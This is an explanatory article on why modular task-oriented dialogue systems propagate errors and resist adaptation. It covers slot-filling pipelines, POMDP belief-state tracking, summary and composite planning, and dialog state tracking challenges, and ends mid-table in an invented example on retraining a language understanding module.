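# Why modular task-oriented dialogue pipelines propagate errors and resist adaptation, and which remedies have been tried

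## What a dialogue pipeline is and the three ways it fails

A task-oriented dialogue system is a program that converses with a user to complete a specific task, such as booking a table or finding a train. Many of these systems descend from GUS, a 1977 travel-planning program whose builders treated the user's request as a form to fill in. Each blank on the form is a slot (destination, date, price range), and what fills it is the slot's value. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Frame-Based Dialogue Systems*, write that this design dominated industrial dialogue systems for over thirty years.

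Filling in a form by conversation involves several different jobs, and engineers have usually written or trained a separate module for each. They connect the modules in a pipeline, where each module takes the previous one's output as its input. The language understanding module (NLU) turns the user's words into structured data. The state tracker keeps a running record of what the user wants. The policy chooses what the system does next, often after a database query, and the response generation module (NLG) puts that choice into words. Voice systems add a speech recogniser at the front and a synthesiser at the end.

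### One turn through the modules

Jurafsky and Martin print a short restaurant dialogue, to which we can add the steps between the user's words and the reply. The user first asks for somewhere cheap, so the dialogue state, the system's record of what the user wants so far, holds a single pair, `price=cheap`. The user then says "Thai food, somewhere downtown".

NLU maps this sentence onto the dialogue act `inform(food=Thai, area=centre)`, a structured label for what the utterance does. It converts "downtown" to "centre" because the database files its restaurants under fixed area names. The tracker merges the new pairs into the old state, producing `price=cheap, food=Thai, area=centre`. The system queries the database with those three conditions and retrieves the record of a restaurant named The House. From the state and the record, the policy picks an action, `inform(name=The House, price=cheap,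 food=Thai)`. It might have asked a further question if there had been forty matches, or proposed another part of town if there had been none. NLG turns the action into the sentence "The House serves cheap Thai food". If the user accepts, the system collects the day, time and number of guests in the same way over later turns, and makes the booking.

In *ESAinsTOD*, Teng, Lu and colleagues (2026) write the chain as functions. The tracker computes B(t) = DST(C(t), B(t−1)), where B(t) is the dialogue state at turn t and C(t) is the conversation so far. The policy computes A(t) = POL(C(t), B(t), E(t)), where E(t) is the database result, and NLG turns the action A(t) into a reply. In this version the later modules also receive the conversation. Older designs gave the later modules less information. In the conventional system that Young, Gašić and colleagues (2013) describe in *POMDP-based Statistical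 Spoken Dialogue Systems*, the action depends on the state alone, so the policy cannot recover anything the tracker has dropped or garbled.

### Why engineers chose it

Software engineers like modules that each do one job (high cohesion) and depend little on one another (low coupling). Nakano, Takeuchi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Dialogue Systems Engineering* that the basic pipeline meets both criteria, so developers can easily replace one module and keep the rest. Separate teams can work on separate modules and reuse a tracker written for one product in another. Toolkits such as Rasa and ConvLab still use variants of the design.

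The data passed between modules is also readable. A developer investigating a complaint about a wrong booking can search the log for the step where the state went wrong, which is much harder when a single neural network maps the conversation straight to a reply.

Each module can learn from examples of its own task, so a designer doesn't need thousands of complete, fully labelled dialogues before starting. Of the eleven public data sets that Teng and colleagues collected, four are labelled only for language understanding. They hold about 61,000 single utterances and no conversations, so they are of little use on their own for training a whole system but work well for training an NLU module. A designer with no data at all can write the policy by hand.

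Even when nothing goes wrong, training the modules separately is a drawback because they cannot share what they learn, as Qin, Pan and colleagues (2023) point out in *End-to-end Task-oriented Dialogue*. For example, what the NLU learns about Thai restaurants does not improve the NLG.

### Error propagation

Suppose NLU gets one value wrong and turns the same sentence into `inform(food=Turkish, area=centre)`. The tracker merges the pair into the state, and the query returns a cheap Turkish restaurant in the centre. The policy offers it, and NLG produces a fluent sentence about the wrong restaurant. Every step after NLU works as intended and would pass a test on correct inputs. This passing of one module's mistake to later modules or later turns is called error propagation.

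A missing value would have done less harm, because the policy can respond to an empty food slot by asking the user, while a wrong value looks just like a right one. Li, Chen and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Investigation of Language Understanding Impact for Reinforcement Learning Based Dialogue Systems*. Their system booked cinema tickets for a user simulator, a program that plays the user, and they injected errors into the NLU output at chosen rates. When they injected one kind of slot error at a time, putting the wrong value in the right slot did more harm than deleting the slot or replacing it with another. Mistakes about what the user was doing, such as labelling a request as informing, mattered less than slot errors.

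They also compared two policies by task success rate, counting a dialogue as a success only if the system booked a film that met all the user's constraints. A hand-written policy succeeded in 41% of dialogues with no injected errors, 21% at an error rate of 10%, and 12% at 20%. A policy trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error for a reward) succeeded in 91%, 79% and 76%. Because the hand-written policy did poorly even without injected errors, the relative decline is more informative than the success rates themselves. At a 10% error rate, it lost about half its successes, while the trained policy lost roughly an eighth. How far an error propagates therefore depends partly on the components downstream of it. Li and colleagues found that trained policies can learn to double-check with the user, which makes conversations slightly longer.

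Designers still have reason to worry, because errors accumulate across modules and turns. If the NLU, tracker and policy are each right on 90% of turns, and their mistakes are independent, all three are right on 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 72.9% of turns. The probability of completing a five-turn dialogue without a mistake is then 0.729⁵, or about 21%. Testing each module separately would show only its 90% accuracy.

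This may be too pessimistic, for several reasons. Errors tend to fall on the same turns, and if the same mumbled sentences cause the errors in all three modules, up to 90% of turns could be error-free. Some slots also don't affect the result. If every cheap Thai restaurant in town is in the centre, losing the area doesn't change which restaurants the system finds. Systems can also check their input with the user. Jurafsky and Martin describe a scheme with three thresholds on the speech recogniser's confidence, under which the system rejects the least certain input, confirms the next band explicitly ("Is that correct?"), confirms the next in passing, and accepts the rest. An explicit question about Turkish food would have caught the mistake but added a turn.

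When a system makes an error, users often try to correct it, and the system may misrecognise the correction too. Litman, Hirschberg and Swerts (2006), in *Characterizing and Predicting Corrections in Spoken Dialogue Systems*, studied calls to TOOT, a telephone service for train information, and labelled 672 of 2,328 user turns (29%) as attempts to correct an earlier failure. People who repeat themselves to a machine tend to speak louder, longer and at a higher pitch. TOOT misrecognised 70% of the corrections in which the researchers could hear this exaggerated speech, and 52% of the others, so one misunderstanding could lead to more. TOOT's grammars covered only expected answers, not corrections, so these rates probably overstate the problem for a more flexible recogniser.

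The 21% figure can also be too optimistic, because it treats each turn as a fresh start. A tracker builds each state on the previous one, so `food=Turkish` stays in the record until something removes it. *Efficient Dialogue State Tracking by Selectively Overwriting Memory* (2019) measured this effect on MultiWOZ 2.1, a corrected edition of a corpus of about 10,000 written dialogues on travel and leisure. The tracker's joint goal accuracy, the share of turns at which every slot in the tracked state is right, was 53.01% when it built on its own earlier states and 81.00% when the researchers gave it the correct previous state at every turn. The error rate was therefore 2.47 times as high with propagation as without it. *Slot Self-Attentive Dialogue State Tracking* (2021) also reports that accuracy fell as dialogues went on, but stayed fairly level when the tracker received the correct previous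 state.

Joint goal accuracy is a harsh measure, though. *Mismatch between Multi-turn Dialogue and its Evaluation Metric in Dialogue State Tracking* (2022) points out that one wrong slot near the start can keep the score at zero for the rest of the dialogue, even if the tracker handles everything afterwards correctly. Some errors are just the right value appearing a turn late. The factor of 2.47 therefore reflects how long mistakes last as well as how many there are, and is not a rate of failed bookings.

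Newer components do not eliminate the problem. *CoDial* (2025), a dialogue system built on large language models, did well on single-domain MultiWOZ dialogues but much worse on those that combine domains, such as taxis and restaurants. The likely cause was errors compounding between state tracking and the choice of the next action, although CoDial was designed for one domain at a time, so the multi-domain dialogues were a hard test.

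### Module mismatch

Module mismatch is the drop in performance when a module's inputs are distributed differently from those it was trained or tuned on. For example, if designers set a policy's confirmation threshold for an NLU that often confused Thai with Turkish and then switch to a better NLU, the system will ask for needless confirmations until someone retunes the threshold.

Zhao and Eskenazi (2016), in *Towards End-to-End Learning for Dialog State Tracking and Management*, called this "process interdependence" and listed it beside credit assignment, the problem of identifying which module caused a failure that appears only at the end. It somewhat weakens the argument from low coupling. Very little data passes between two modules, and replacing one may require no change to the other's code, but the other's performance can still depend on the statistics of its input.

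### State growth

In state growth, the number of distinct dialogue states and action combinations multiplies as designers add slots. If the system records only whether each slot is empty, filled or confirmed, n slots give 3ⁿ states. Four slots give 81 states, and ten give 59,049.

That count ignores the slots' values. A slot with V possible values can also be empty, so it has V + 1 conditions, and the total number of states is the product of (V + 1) over all the slots. In *The Second Dialog State Tracking Challenge*, Henderson, Thomson and Williams describe a 2014 competition on restaurant search in which the user could specify an area (5 values), a type of food (91), a price range (3) and a restaurant name (113). That gives 6 × 92 × 4 × 114 = 251,712 states, or 374,325 if each slot also allows "don't care". The name slot alone multiplies the total by more than a hundred, though barely any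 callers asked for a restaurant by name.

The number of single actions grows much more slowly. With six kinds of action (request a value, confirm it, and so on) and n slots, there are 6n. But a reply can combine several actions, such as confirming the Thai food while asking about the price. If the policy can include or omit one action for each slot, there are 2ⁿ possible combinations, or 16 for four slots and 1,024 for ten.

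A policy has to connect states with actions, so the number of possible pairs is the number of states times the number of actions. In *Learning Multi-Goal Dialogue Strategies Using Reinforcement Learning With Reduced State-Action Spaces*, Cuayáhuitl, Renals and colleagues (2006) describe a small system with seven slots, five conditions per slot and six kinds of action. It has 5⁷ = 78,125 states and 42 single actions, which gives a learning program about 3.3 million pairs to try. Young and colleagues estimate that a moderately sized system easily has more than 10¹⁰ states.

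These figures can overstate how much a designer has to write or a program has to learn, because many combinations make no sense and the remaining states don't each need their own rule. Cuayáhuitl and colleagues cut 94% of the state-action pairs from three simulated travel systems by ruling out invalid ones, such as offering a flight before the user has confirmed the details, and the policies trained on what remained performed no worse. Jurafsky and Martin describe the policy of early commercial systems as asking questions until all the slots are full, querying the database and reporting back. That one rule covers all 59,049 states of the ten-slot system, but it makes no provision for a doubtful value or a change of mind. The number of rules starts to climb when designers want different behaviour in different states, and the full number of combinations becomes a problem when they draw a flow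 chart with a box for every situation.

Designers can also shrink the state by leaving information out. *Optimizing Dialogue Management with Reinforcement Learning* (Singh, Litman and colleagues, 2002) describes NJFun, an experimental system whose state deliberately omitted potentially helpful information about the dialogue so far. This reduced the state space to 62 states, 42 of which gave the policy a choice between two actions. Those choices allow 2⁴² policies, more than four trillion, but a learning program has to settle only 42 choices, and for each one it can use evidence from every dialogue that passes through that state.

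Another solution is to treat the slots separately. Entrants to the 2014 competition had to give a probability for each possible state, but the rules let them supply one set of probabilities per slot and multiply them. For the four restaurant slots, not counting "don't care", that means 6 + 92 + 4 + 114 = 216 numbers instead of 251,712. This assumes that the slots are independent, which is doubtful because diners' food preferences and budgets tend to be related.

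## From hand-written rules to belief states, 1990s to 2013

Through the 1990s and 2000s, companies that ran telephone dialogue systems mostly had designers write the policy by hand. Some designers drew a call flow, a flow chart whose boxes hold the system's utterances and whose arrows hold conditions on the caller's reply. Others wrote a form-filling manager, which applies a general rule to the record of slots, such as "ask for the first empty one", and so lets callers give several values at once. Williams's *Integrating expert knowledge into POMDP optimization for spoken dialog systems* describes the conventional controller as a pair of functions. G(n) = a gives the system's next action in dialogue state n, and F(n, o) = n′ gives the next state after the speech recogniser returns an observation o.

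The system is always in exactly one state n and acts as though that state were correct. F must resolve any doubt about what the caller said as soon as the words arrive.

### Thresholds and confirmation questions

Designers set thresholds on the recogniser's confidence score to decide how to handle each result. The simplest scheme had three bands, for accepting, confirming or rejecting it. Explicit confirmation questions draw short, regular answers that are easy to recognise, while confirming in passing ("OK, Boston. And where to?") is quicker but less reliable.

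No setting of the thresholds cleanly separates right results from wrong ones. *A case study of applying decision theory in the real world* (Williams, 2010) gives figures from AT&T's commercial systems. For a yes/no question, the recogniser was right 99.8% of the time when callers used a phrase it had been designed for, but 7.7% of replies were something else, such as a change of subject or a remark to a colleague, and overall accuracy was 92.1%. Accuracy was 77.6% when the system asked for the caller's city and state, a question with about 30,000 possible answers. For that question, the system accepted a correct result on 60.3% of turns and a wrong one on 4.9%. In every hundred turns, it therefore did not accept about 17 correct results and 17 wrong ones, and roughly one in thirteen of the results it accepted was wrong.

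One accepted error can derail a whole call. Williams reprints a conversation with the Communicator, a travel system at Carnegie Mellon University. When the system asks for the caller's full name, the recogniser returns "Athens in Akron". The system treats Athens as a destination and asks whether the caller means the one in Georgia or the one in Greece. The caller says "Neither", which fits no branch, so the system apologises and repeats the question. The caller gives up and says "Georgia", and the system begins planning a flight *from* Athens. It asks which city the trip starts from only after the caller has asked to start over and confirmed the request. The detour takes eight turns. The recogniser then makes another error, returning "Hilton Ontario" when the caller answers "Hamilton, Ontario".

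The obvious repairs all have drawbacks. Confirming every city explicitly adds a turn to calls that were going well, raising the threshold discards more correct answers, and ignoring place names when the system has asked for the caller's name misses destinations that callers volunteer early.

Each repair also adds branches. With three confidence bands, a single question can lead to three different next steps. The confirmation question in the middle band adds several more, one for each kind of reply: yes, no, silence, noise, or a correction such as "No, to London", whose new value has its own confidence score and must be sorted into the three bands again. Corrections are too common to leave out. Williams and Young (2007), in *Scaling POMDPs for spoken dialog management*, fitted a model of caller behaviour to half of 144 travel conversations that pairs of people held through a simulated speech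 recogniser. In that model, about a fifth of replies to a confirmation question contain the value as well as the yes or no.

If a caller gives two values in one sentence, their scores can fall into the three bands in nine ways, and three values can do so in 27. These multiply the 3ⁿ combinations that arise because each of n slots can be empty, filled or confirmed. Williams estimates that a large commercial design has about 100 pages of flow charts covering perhaps 1,000 situations, and thinks no single designer could hold ten times that many in mind.

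### Carrying the uncertainty forward

The first major remedy was to replace the single dialogue state with a belief state, a probability distribution over all possible dialogue states. The system revises this distribution after every turn, so it does not have to decide on each value as it arrives.

The mathematical framework for this is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), which researchers began applying to small dialogue problems around 2000. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and the system's action. "Partially observable" means that the system never sees the state, only noisy evidence about it. A POMDP consists of

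- a set of states s, a set of actions a and a set of observations o;
- a transition probability P(s′|s,a), the chance that the state becomes s′ after action a;
- an observation probability P(o|s′,a), the chance of receiving o if the state is now s′;
- a reward r(s,a), a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less, and a starting belief state.

After each action and observation, the system updates its belief b with Bayes' rule:

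b′(s′) = k · P(o|s′,a) · Σₛ P(s′|s,a) b(s)

The sum carries the old beliefs forward, allowing for the chance that the user has changed their mind. The observation probability then raises the belief in states that would explain the new evidence and lowers it in those that wouldn't. The constant k makes the resulting beliefs add up to 1.

Suppose a caller wants Thai food, and the only possible values are Thai and Turkish, each starting at 0.5. Over a poor line, the recogniser returns "Turkish", which it does with probability 0.6 when the caller wants Turkish food and 0.4 when the caller wants Thai. If callers never change their minds, the sum equals the old belief. Multiplying each probability by the old belief gives 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 for Turkish and 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 for Thai, and dividing by their total gives new beliefs of 0.6 and 0.4.

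The system asks again. The line is clearer this time, and the recogniser returns "Thai", a result with probability 0.8 if the caller wants Thai and 0.2 if not. Multiplying these by the previous beliefs gives 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 for Thai and 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 for Turkish. With k = 1/0.44, the new beliefs are 0.727 for Thai and 0.273 for Turkish, so Thai has replaced Turkish as the more likely request.

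A form-filling manager that overwrites old values with new ones would also have ended up with Thai. The two methods give different results if the clear answer comes first and the poor one second. If the user's goal stays fixed, the order of the evidence doesn't affect the belief state, so Thai still ends at 0.727, while the overwriting manager replaces a good value with a bad one.

A belief state can also accumulate weak evidence. In an example from Williams, the recogniser returns the correct value twice, but a conventional system discards both results because their scores fall below the rejection threshold of 0.40. In the two-value example, two weak results, each favouring Thai by 0.6 to 0.4, would raise its probability from 0.5 to 0.69. A belief state can use the recogniser's second and third guesses in the same way. Williams reports that when the top guess is wrong, the right answer is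 further down the list about half the time.

The arithmetic treats each recognition error as independent of the last, which makes the method look better than it is. If a caller's accent regularly makes "Thai" come out as "Turkish", every repetition will raise the probability of Turkish. The calls to TOOT, where the recogniser got more than half of the callers' corrections wrong, suggest that real errors do cluster.

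A policy in a POMDP chooses an action for each belief state, and planning means finding the policy with the highest expected total reward. Williams illustrates this with a small travel system whose rewards are +10 for the correct ticket, −10 for a wrong one and −1 for each question. If we apply these rewards to the restaurant example and ignore the discount, offering Thai food at a belief of 0.727 has an expected reward of 7.27 − 2.73, or about 4.5 points. If the system first asks once more and gets another answer that is right 80% of the time, whichever value comes back will be the more probable one. The system will then be right 80% of the time, for an expected reward of 8 − 2 − 1 = 5 points, so asking is slightly better. If each question lost two points instead, asking would yield only 4, and it would be better to make the offer immediately.

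So nobody has to set a confirmation threshold by hand. The threshold follows from the rewards and the error rates, and it can differ between situations.

### Why exact planning breaks down

To find the best policy exactly, a program has to compare conditional plans, which specify a first action, then a second action for each possible observation, and so on. With |A| actions and |O| observations, the number of t-step plans is |A| raised to the power (|O|ᵗ − 1)/(|O| − 1). Four actions and two observations give 4⁷ = 16,384 three-step plans and 4¹⁵, more than a billion, four-step plans. Planners discard most of these along the way, but exact methods still become impractical at around ten states, actions and observations, according to *Scaling POMDPs for spoken dialog management*.

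Approximate planners do much better. Point-based value iteration plans only for a sample of belief states that the system is likely to reach, and can handle thousands of states. But even a small dialogue task, with five slots of 100 values each, has 100⁵, or ten billion, possible user goals. The number of actions also grows with the number of values, because confirming London and confirming Leeds are different actions.

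Merging similar states, a common technique in other fields, doesn't help much here because the system couldn't usefully confirm a merged state such as "from London or Leeds" or print it on a ticket.

The belief update has a similar problem. Williams considers four slots with 1,000 values each, which give 10¹² possible user goals and about as many possible utterances. A direct update runs through every combination of old and new goal with old and new utterance, which takes 10⁴⁸ steps per turn.

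### Planning with a summary of the belief

Williams and Young, in *Scaling Up POMDPs for Dialog Management*, published a way round the planning problem in 2005. It exploits the fact that a sensible system only ever confirms or acts on the most probable value of a slot. The planner therefore doesn't need to know which city is in the lead, only how far ahead it is. Their method, the summary POMDP, works as follows:

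1. The system keeps the full belief state and updates it as before.
2. For each slot, it reduces the distribution to two numbers, the probability of the best value and the probability of all the rest.
3. A policy maps these summaries to a summary action, such as "confirm the destination".
4. The system fills in the most probable value and asks, for example, "To London, is that right?"

To learn the policy, a program runs the full model with random actions, records how the summaries change and what rewards follow, and uses these records to plan. With two slots of 1,000 values each, the full problem has a million user goals and more than a million actions. In the summary, each slot has six possible combinations (best or rest, at one of three stages of confirmation), so the two slots together give 36 states, and there are only five actions.

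This stops the number of states from growing with the number of values per slot, but it still grows exponentially with the number of slots, because six conditions for each of n slots make 6ⁿ states. *Scaling POMDPs for dialog management with composite summary point-based value iteration (CSPBVI)* (Williams and Young, 2006) found that the summary method no longer produced a good policy with three slots.

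The composite method in the paper's title plans a separate policy for each slot, with six states and three actions (ask, confirm, submit). Five slots therefore need five small policies instead of one policy over 6⁵ = 7,776 states. At each turn, every slot's policy proposes an action, and a hand-written rule chooses among the proposals. In the travel system, the rule takes the first "ask", or the first "confirm" if there is no "ask", and submits the booking only when every slot proposes "submit".

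The 2007 paper illustrates this with a caller who wants to go from London to Cambridge. Asked for the origin, the caller says "London", but the recogniser returns "Leeds" with a score of 0.67. Leeds becomes the most likely origin, and the origin policy proposes confirming it. The destination policy proposes asking for the destination, which takes priority. The caller says "To Cambridge", and the recogniser returns "From Oxford" at 0.45. People rarely answer a question about their destination with an origin, so the update gives "From Oxford" little weight. The system repeats the question, and the recogniser correctly returns Cambridge at 0.97.

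The system then asks, "From Leeds, right?" The caller answers "No, from London", but the recogniser returns "No, to Edinburgh", scoring the "no" at 0.78 and Edinburgh at 0.13. Leeds loses most of its probability, while Cambridge keeps nearly all of its own. After one more question settles the origin, the system prints the right ticket despite three misrecognitions, although nobody wrote a branch to handle any of them.

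The drawback is that each policy plans as though answers about one slot never contain information about another. The researchers justified this by observing that people mostly answer the question they hear, but their own data are mixed. People asked to confirm an origin also gave the destination 24.5% of the time in the half of the conversations used for training, and 52.2% of the time in the other half. The belief update still uses the extra information, so the caller doesn't have to repeat it, but the planner can't choose a question in the hope of getting two answers.

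### Tracking without listing every state

To make the update itself manageable, researchers first split the state into the user's goal g, the user's actual last utterance u and a record h of the dialogue so far. In the form that Young and colleagues give in their 2013 review, the update becomes

b′(g′,u′,h′) = k · P(o|u′) · P(u′|g′,a) · Σg P(g′|g,a) · Σh P(h′|g′,u′,h,a) b(g,h)

The first probability describes recognition errors, and the second describes how users respond to the system's last action. The second is why "From Oxford" did little damage. The other two cover goal changes and record keeping. Developers can estimate each probability from data or write it by hand, which is much easier than filling in one huge table.

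The user's goal is still too large to track as a whole, so a factored POMDP splits it again into slots, each with its own distribution, and keeps only a few chosen dependencies between them. In one tourist system, the type of food and the area each depend on the type of venue but not on each other. This lets the user change one slot at any time. It also discards real connections, such as the town having far more restaurants in the centre, and the computation still grows with the number of values per slot.

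The Hidden Information State model keeps the connections. Young, Schatzmann and colleagues built it into a tourist information system in *The Hidden Information State Approach to Dialog Management*. The model groups user goals into partitions and treats all the goals in a partition alike until something in the conversation separates them. The system starts with one partition, "some venue", with probability 1. If the recogniser's list of guesses includes a request for a bar, the system splits off a partition for bars. The prior probability of a bar is 0.4, so the new partition gets 0.4 and the other venues keep 0.6. The split only divides existing probability, and the ordinary update follows. Values that nobody mentions never need a separate partition. For planning, the system summarises the belief much as a summary POMDP does.

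A telephone directory example in Williams's 2010 paper shows why the connections matter. In the directory, Jason Williams has a prior probability of 1% and Jason Wilson 0.1%. A caller has asked for someone named Jason, and the recogniser now returns two surnames, Wilson at 0.6 and Williams at 0.1. A system that tracked first names and surnames separately would strongly favour Wilson. When they are tracked together, Jason Williams has a probability of 0.618 after the update, and all the other Jasons together have 0.378.

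Partitions work best when the user's goal stays fixed, which the basic model assumes. Their number also grows exponentially with the length of the conversation, so the system has to merge improbable ones. Young and colleagues note that an early merging scheme could lose a probable value if its probability was spread over many small partitions, and that later versions checked each slot's total before merging. According to Williams, no method as of 2010 could handle changes of goal, connections between slots and an unlimited number of values all at once.

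A simpler alternative is to run several conventional dialogue managers in parallel, each following a different interpretation of what the user said, and assign a probability to each. Young and colleagues describe this as an easy way to upgrade existing systems.

### Results in simulation

The usual comparison was with a Markov decision process (MDP), which also learns a policy from rewards but keeps a single dialogue state and treats it as known. The experiments below used only simulated users and scored systems by total reward. Their error rates are the proportion of concepts or dialogue acts, not words, that the simulated recogniser got wrong.

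| Method | Task | Error rate | Baseline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct POMDP, Williams | Travel between 3 cities, 2 slots, 1,944 states | Varied | MDP and three hand-written policies | POMDP ahead, by a growing margin over the MDP as errors rose |
| Summary POMDP, Williams and Young | 1 slot, 3 to 5,000 values | 30% | Direct approximate planning | Equal on small problems, then better; baseline found no policy above 100 values |
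| Composite method, Williams and Young | 2 slots, 100 values each | 5% to 65% | Summary POMDP | Similar |
| Composite method, *Scaling POMDPs for spoken dialog management* | 1 to 5 slots, 100 values each | 0%, 30%, 50% | Two MDPs | Equal at 0%, ahead at 30% and 50% |
| Same | Same | Same | Two hand-written policies | Ahead at every rate |
| Hidden Information State, Young, Schatzmann and colleagues | Tourist information | 0% to 20% | None | Reward rose with training and fell as errors increased |

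The comparison with the MDPs is the most informative, because one of them used the same slot-by-slot planning and the same rule for choosing among proposals. It scored the same at 0% errors, so the advantage at 30% and 50% came from keeping several possibilities open. The advantage remained when both systems received confidence scores and the MDP could distinguish high from low.

The hand-written policies were easier to beat because they ignored how reliable the recogniser was. One confirmed every unconfirmed value and the other asked for it again, so both wasted turns even when there were no errors to catch. At a 50% error rate, their reward per slot fell steeply as slots were added, while the composite method's fell gradually. A commercial design with tuned thresholds would probably have done better than either hand-written policy.

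The simulated errors also favoured belief tracking. A misrecognised value was equally likely to be replaced by any other value, so the same mistake rarely happened twice. Williams and Young noticed that the summary method improved as they added values to a slot, because repeated mistakes became less likely. They cautioned that with a real recogniser, more values may mean more errors.

Belief tracking didn't make conversations smooth, either. In a sample dialogue from the Hidden Information State system, with an error rate of about 15%, the user asks for a restaurant three times before the system stops asking about hotels and asks which of the two the user wants. But evidence for Russian food builds up in the meantime, and the system eventually recommends an expensive Russian restaurant, as the user wanted.

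### Objections, and a compromise with hand-written rules

These systems still needed a lot of manual design. A designer chose which features of the belief the planner would receive, which summary actions it could take and, in the composite method, the rule for choosing among proposals. Leaving out a feature could hide a distinction that mattered. Designers also chose the rewards, and Williams admits that practitioners tried different values until the resulting policy looked reasonable. All this was still less work than writing an action for each of 1,000 situations, but it required skills that most call-flow designers didn't have.

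Reliance on simulated users was a more serious weakness. The Hidden Information State system needed about 100,000 dialogues to learn a policy, far too many to hold with real people, so the policy's quality depended on the simulator. Williams cites studies in which policies trained on a very simple simulated user did well with that simulator but very poorly with more realistic ones. Researchers responded by using two user models, a simple one inside the belief update and a more elaborate one to generate training conversations.

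Williams and Young tested their composite policy on a second simulated user, fitted to the half of the conversations they had held back, and the policy's reward fell only slightly. This shows that the policy tolerated different habits of speech. The test was a weaker check on real use, because both halves came from the same collection and the simulated recogniser made the same kind of random errors in each. Williams also refers to trials with paid participants in which POMDP systems completed more dialogues than hand-written ones and handled errors better than MDPs.

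Companies also objected that POMDP planners could not guarantee required behavior, a problem that better simulation could not solve. A bank, for example, needs a guarantee that its system will verify a password before moving money. A POMDP planner may choose any action at any time, and a large penalty for skipping the password makes that choice less likely but does not rule it out. The penalty also complicates the model, because the state must then record everything the password rule depends on.

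In 2008, Williams responded by running a hand-written controller and a POMDP side by side. The function G(n), which used to return one action, now returns a set of permitted actions, and the POMDP picks the one with the highest expected reward. For example, the set excludes the transfer if the password is unverified. The designer can permit a single action where they are sure what should happen, which makes the system behave exactly like a call flow, and leave the choice open elsewhere.

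He tried this on a voice dialler at AT&T that connected callers to any of 50,000 employees. On the first turn, the controller allowed only a question about the name. It allowed a question about the city only if several employees shared the most probable name, and a transfer only after the system had tried to get confirmation. The POMDP chose among the permitted actions using five features, including the probability of the leading name and whether that person had both an office and a mobile number. The reward was −1 for each system action, +20 for a correct transfer and −20 for a wrong one.

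Williams built the simulation from the logs of 320 real calls and compared the combined system with the existing hand-written dialler and with a POMDP free to take any action. He trained the two learning systems on between 10 and 10,000 simulated dialogues, repeated each run ten times and tested every policy on 1,000 more dialogues. With enough training, both put more calls through to the right person than the hand-written dialler did, and all three systems took about four turns. The two learning systems levelled off at roughly the same success rate, but the combined system reached it with many fewer training dialogues and varied less from run to run. The hand-written rules therefore reduced performance little or not at all, and they kept pointless actions out of the planner's search.

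AT&T installed one of the combined policies on its internal telephone system, where it responded as quickly as the old dialler, though the paper has no success rates from real calls. The controller can guarantee that the system asks for confirmation before a transfer, but not that the recogniser gets the caller's answer right. The policy learned to judge that answer from the errors one recogniser made in 320 calls.

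## Why retraining one module upsets the others, from 2013 onward

Researchers usually built a belief-state system's tracker and policy together, which made it hard to compare trackers across groups. In 2013, the first Dialog State Tracking Challenge separated the two. Its organisers released logs of telephone calls to bus-timetable systems in Pittsburgh, labelled with what the callers had actually wanted. Entrants trained trackers on some of the calls and ran them turn by turn on others, and the organisers scored the output against the labels. This turned tracking into ordinary supervised learning, in which a program learns from examples with known answers. A team could now work on tracking without a policy, a user simulator or live callers.

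### Trackers trained on another system's calls

The tracker's output cannot change what happens next in a logged dialogue. If a tracker predicts at the second turn that the caller wants Turkish food, the next question in the log is still the one the original system asked. In a live system, the policy would act on the tracker's output, and the caller would answer a different question.

We can see the dependence by writing out the probability of a conversation. Let h(t) be everything that has happened before turn t, a(t) the system's action and o(t) the NLU output for the caller's reply. Then

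P(conversation) = ∏ₜ π(a(t) | h(t)) · P(o(t) | h(t), a(t))

The first factor is the policy. Changing it changes the histories that reach the tracker, even if the callers and the NLU stay the same. If the logged system confirmed every value explicitly, a tracker trained on its calls can learn to give a value little weight until the caller says "yes". Under a policy that rarely asks for confirmation, callers rarely say "yes", so correct values stay at a low probability. The second challenge, in 2014, was designed to include this problem, with test calls from a dialogue manager that had produced none of the training calls.

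It was also unclear whether a better score on logs would lead to better dialogues. Lee (2014), in *Extrinsic Evaluation of Dialog State Tracking and Predictive Metrics for Dialog Policy Optimization*, used the output of each tracker in the first challenge to train a policy by off-policy reinforcement learning, which estimates from one system's logs how well a different policy would have done. Better tracking did lead to better policies. That supports working on trackers separately, but Lee optimised a policy for each tracker, and so did not test what happens when a team installs a new tracker and keeps the old policy.

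The tracker has the same problem with its input. Xie, Sun and colleagues (2015), in *Recurrent Polynomial Network for Dialogue State Tracking with Mismatched Semantic Parsers*, trained four trackers on the output of one NLU module and tested them on the output of six, using tourist-information dialogues from the third challenge. One of the six was the organisers' module. They trained two others on data with simulated speech-recognition errors, made two more by averaging those with the organisers' module, and gave the last one perfect transcripts.

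Two of these modules found the right dialogue acts and values almost equally well, with F-scores (which combine missed and spurious items) of 0.837 and 0.835. But their item cross entropy, which also accounts for confidence scores and is better when lower, was 1.425 and 1.235. A tracker that relies on those confidence scores therefore receives noticeably different data from two modules that score nearly the same on a standard test.

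The researchers' own tracker did best on all six. It calculates its belief in a value as a polynomial of its previous belief and the NLU's current scores for and against the value. Training adjusts coefficients that initially satisfy some common-sense constraints, for example that more support from the NLU must never lower the belief. Xie and colleagues conclude that this makes the tracker robust to mismatched input. However, it also came first when the training and test modules were the same, so it may have won partly because it was a better tracker in general.

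### How a more accurate module can make the system worse

The same thing can happen between the NLU and the policy. Let u be what the user means, o the NLU's output including its confidence score, π(o) the action that the policy takes, and r the reward. For a single turn, the expected reward is

J(π, P) = Σᵤ p(u) Σₒ P(o | u) · r(u, π(o))

Designers choose the policy π_old that maximises the reward J(π, P_old), where P_old describes the errors of their current NLU. When they replace only the NLU, the reward becomes J(π_old, P_new). Another policy may now do better, and the reward can even be lower than before the update. This can happen even if the new NLU is more accurate, because accuracy measures only how often the value in o matches u. It leaves out the confidence score, which the policy uses, and gives every mistake the same weight.

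In an invented example, a restaurant system's policy accepts any value with a confidence score above a fixed threshold and asks the user to confirm the rest. The old NLU is right on 80% of turns. Its score passes the threshold on 60% of turns, and it is right on 97% of those. The new NLU is right on 88% of turns, but it also gives higher confidence scores. Its score passes the threshold on 95% of turns, and it is right on only 90% of those.

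| Per 100 turns | Old NLU | New NLU, same threshold | New NLU, higher threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct NLU results | 80 | 88 | 88 |
| Values accepted without asking | 60 | 95 | 70 |
| Wrong values accepted | 1.8 | 9.5 | 1.4 |
| Confirmation questions | 40 | 5 | 30 |
| Total cost, in points | 76 | 195 | 58 |

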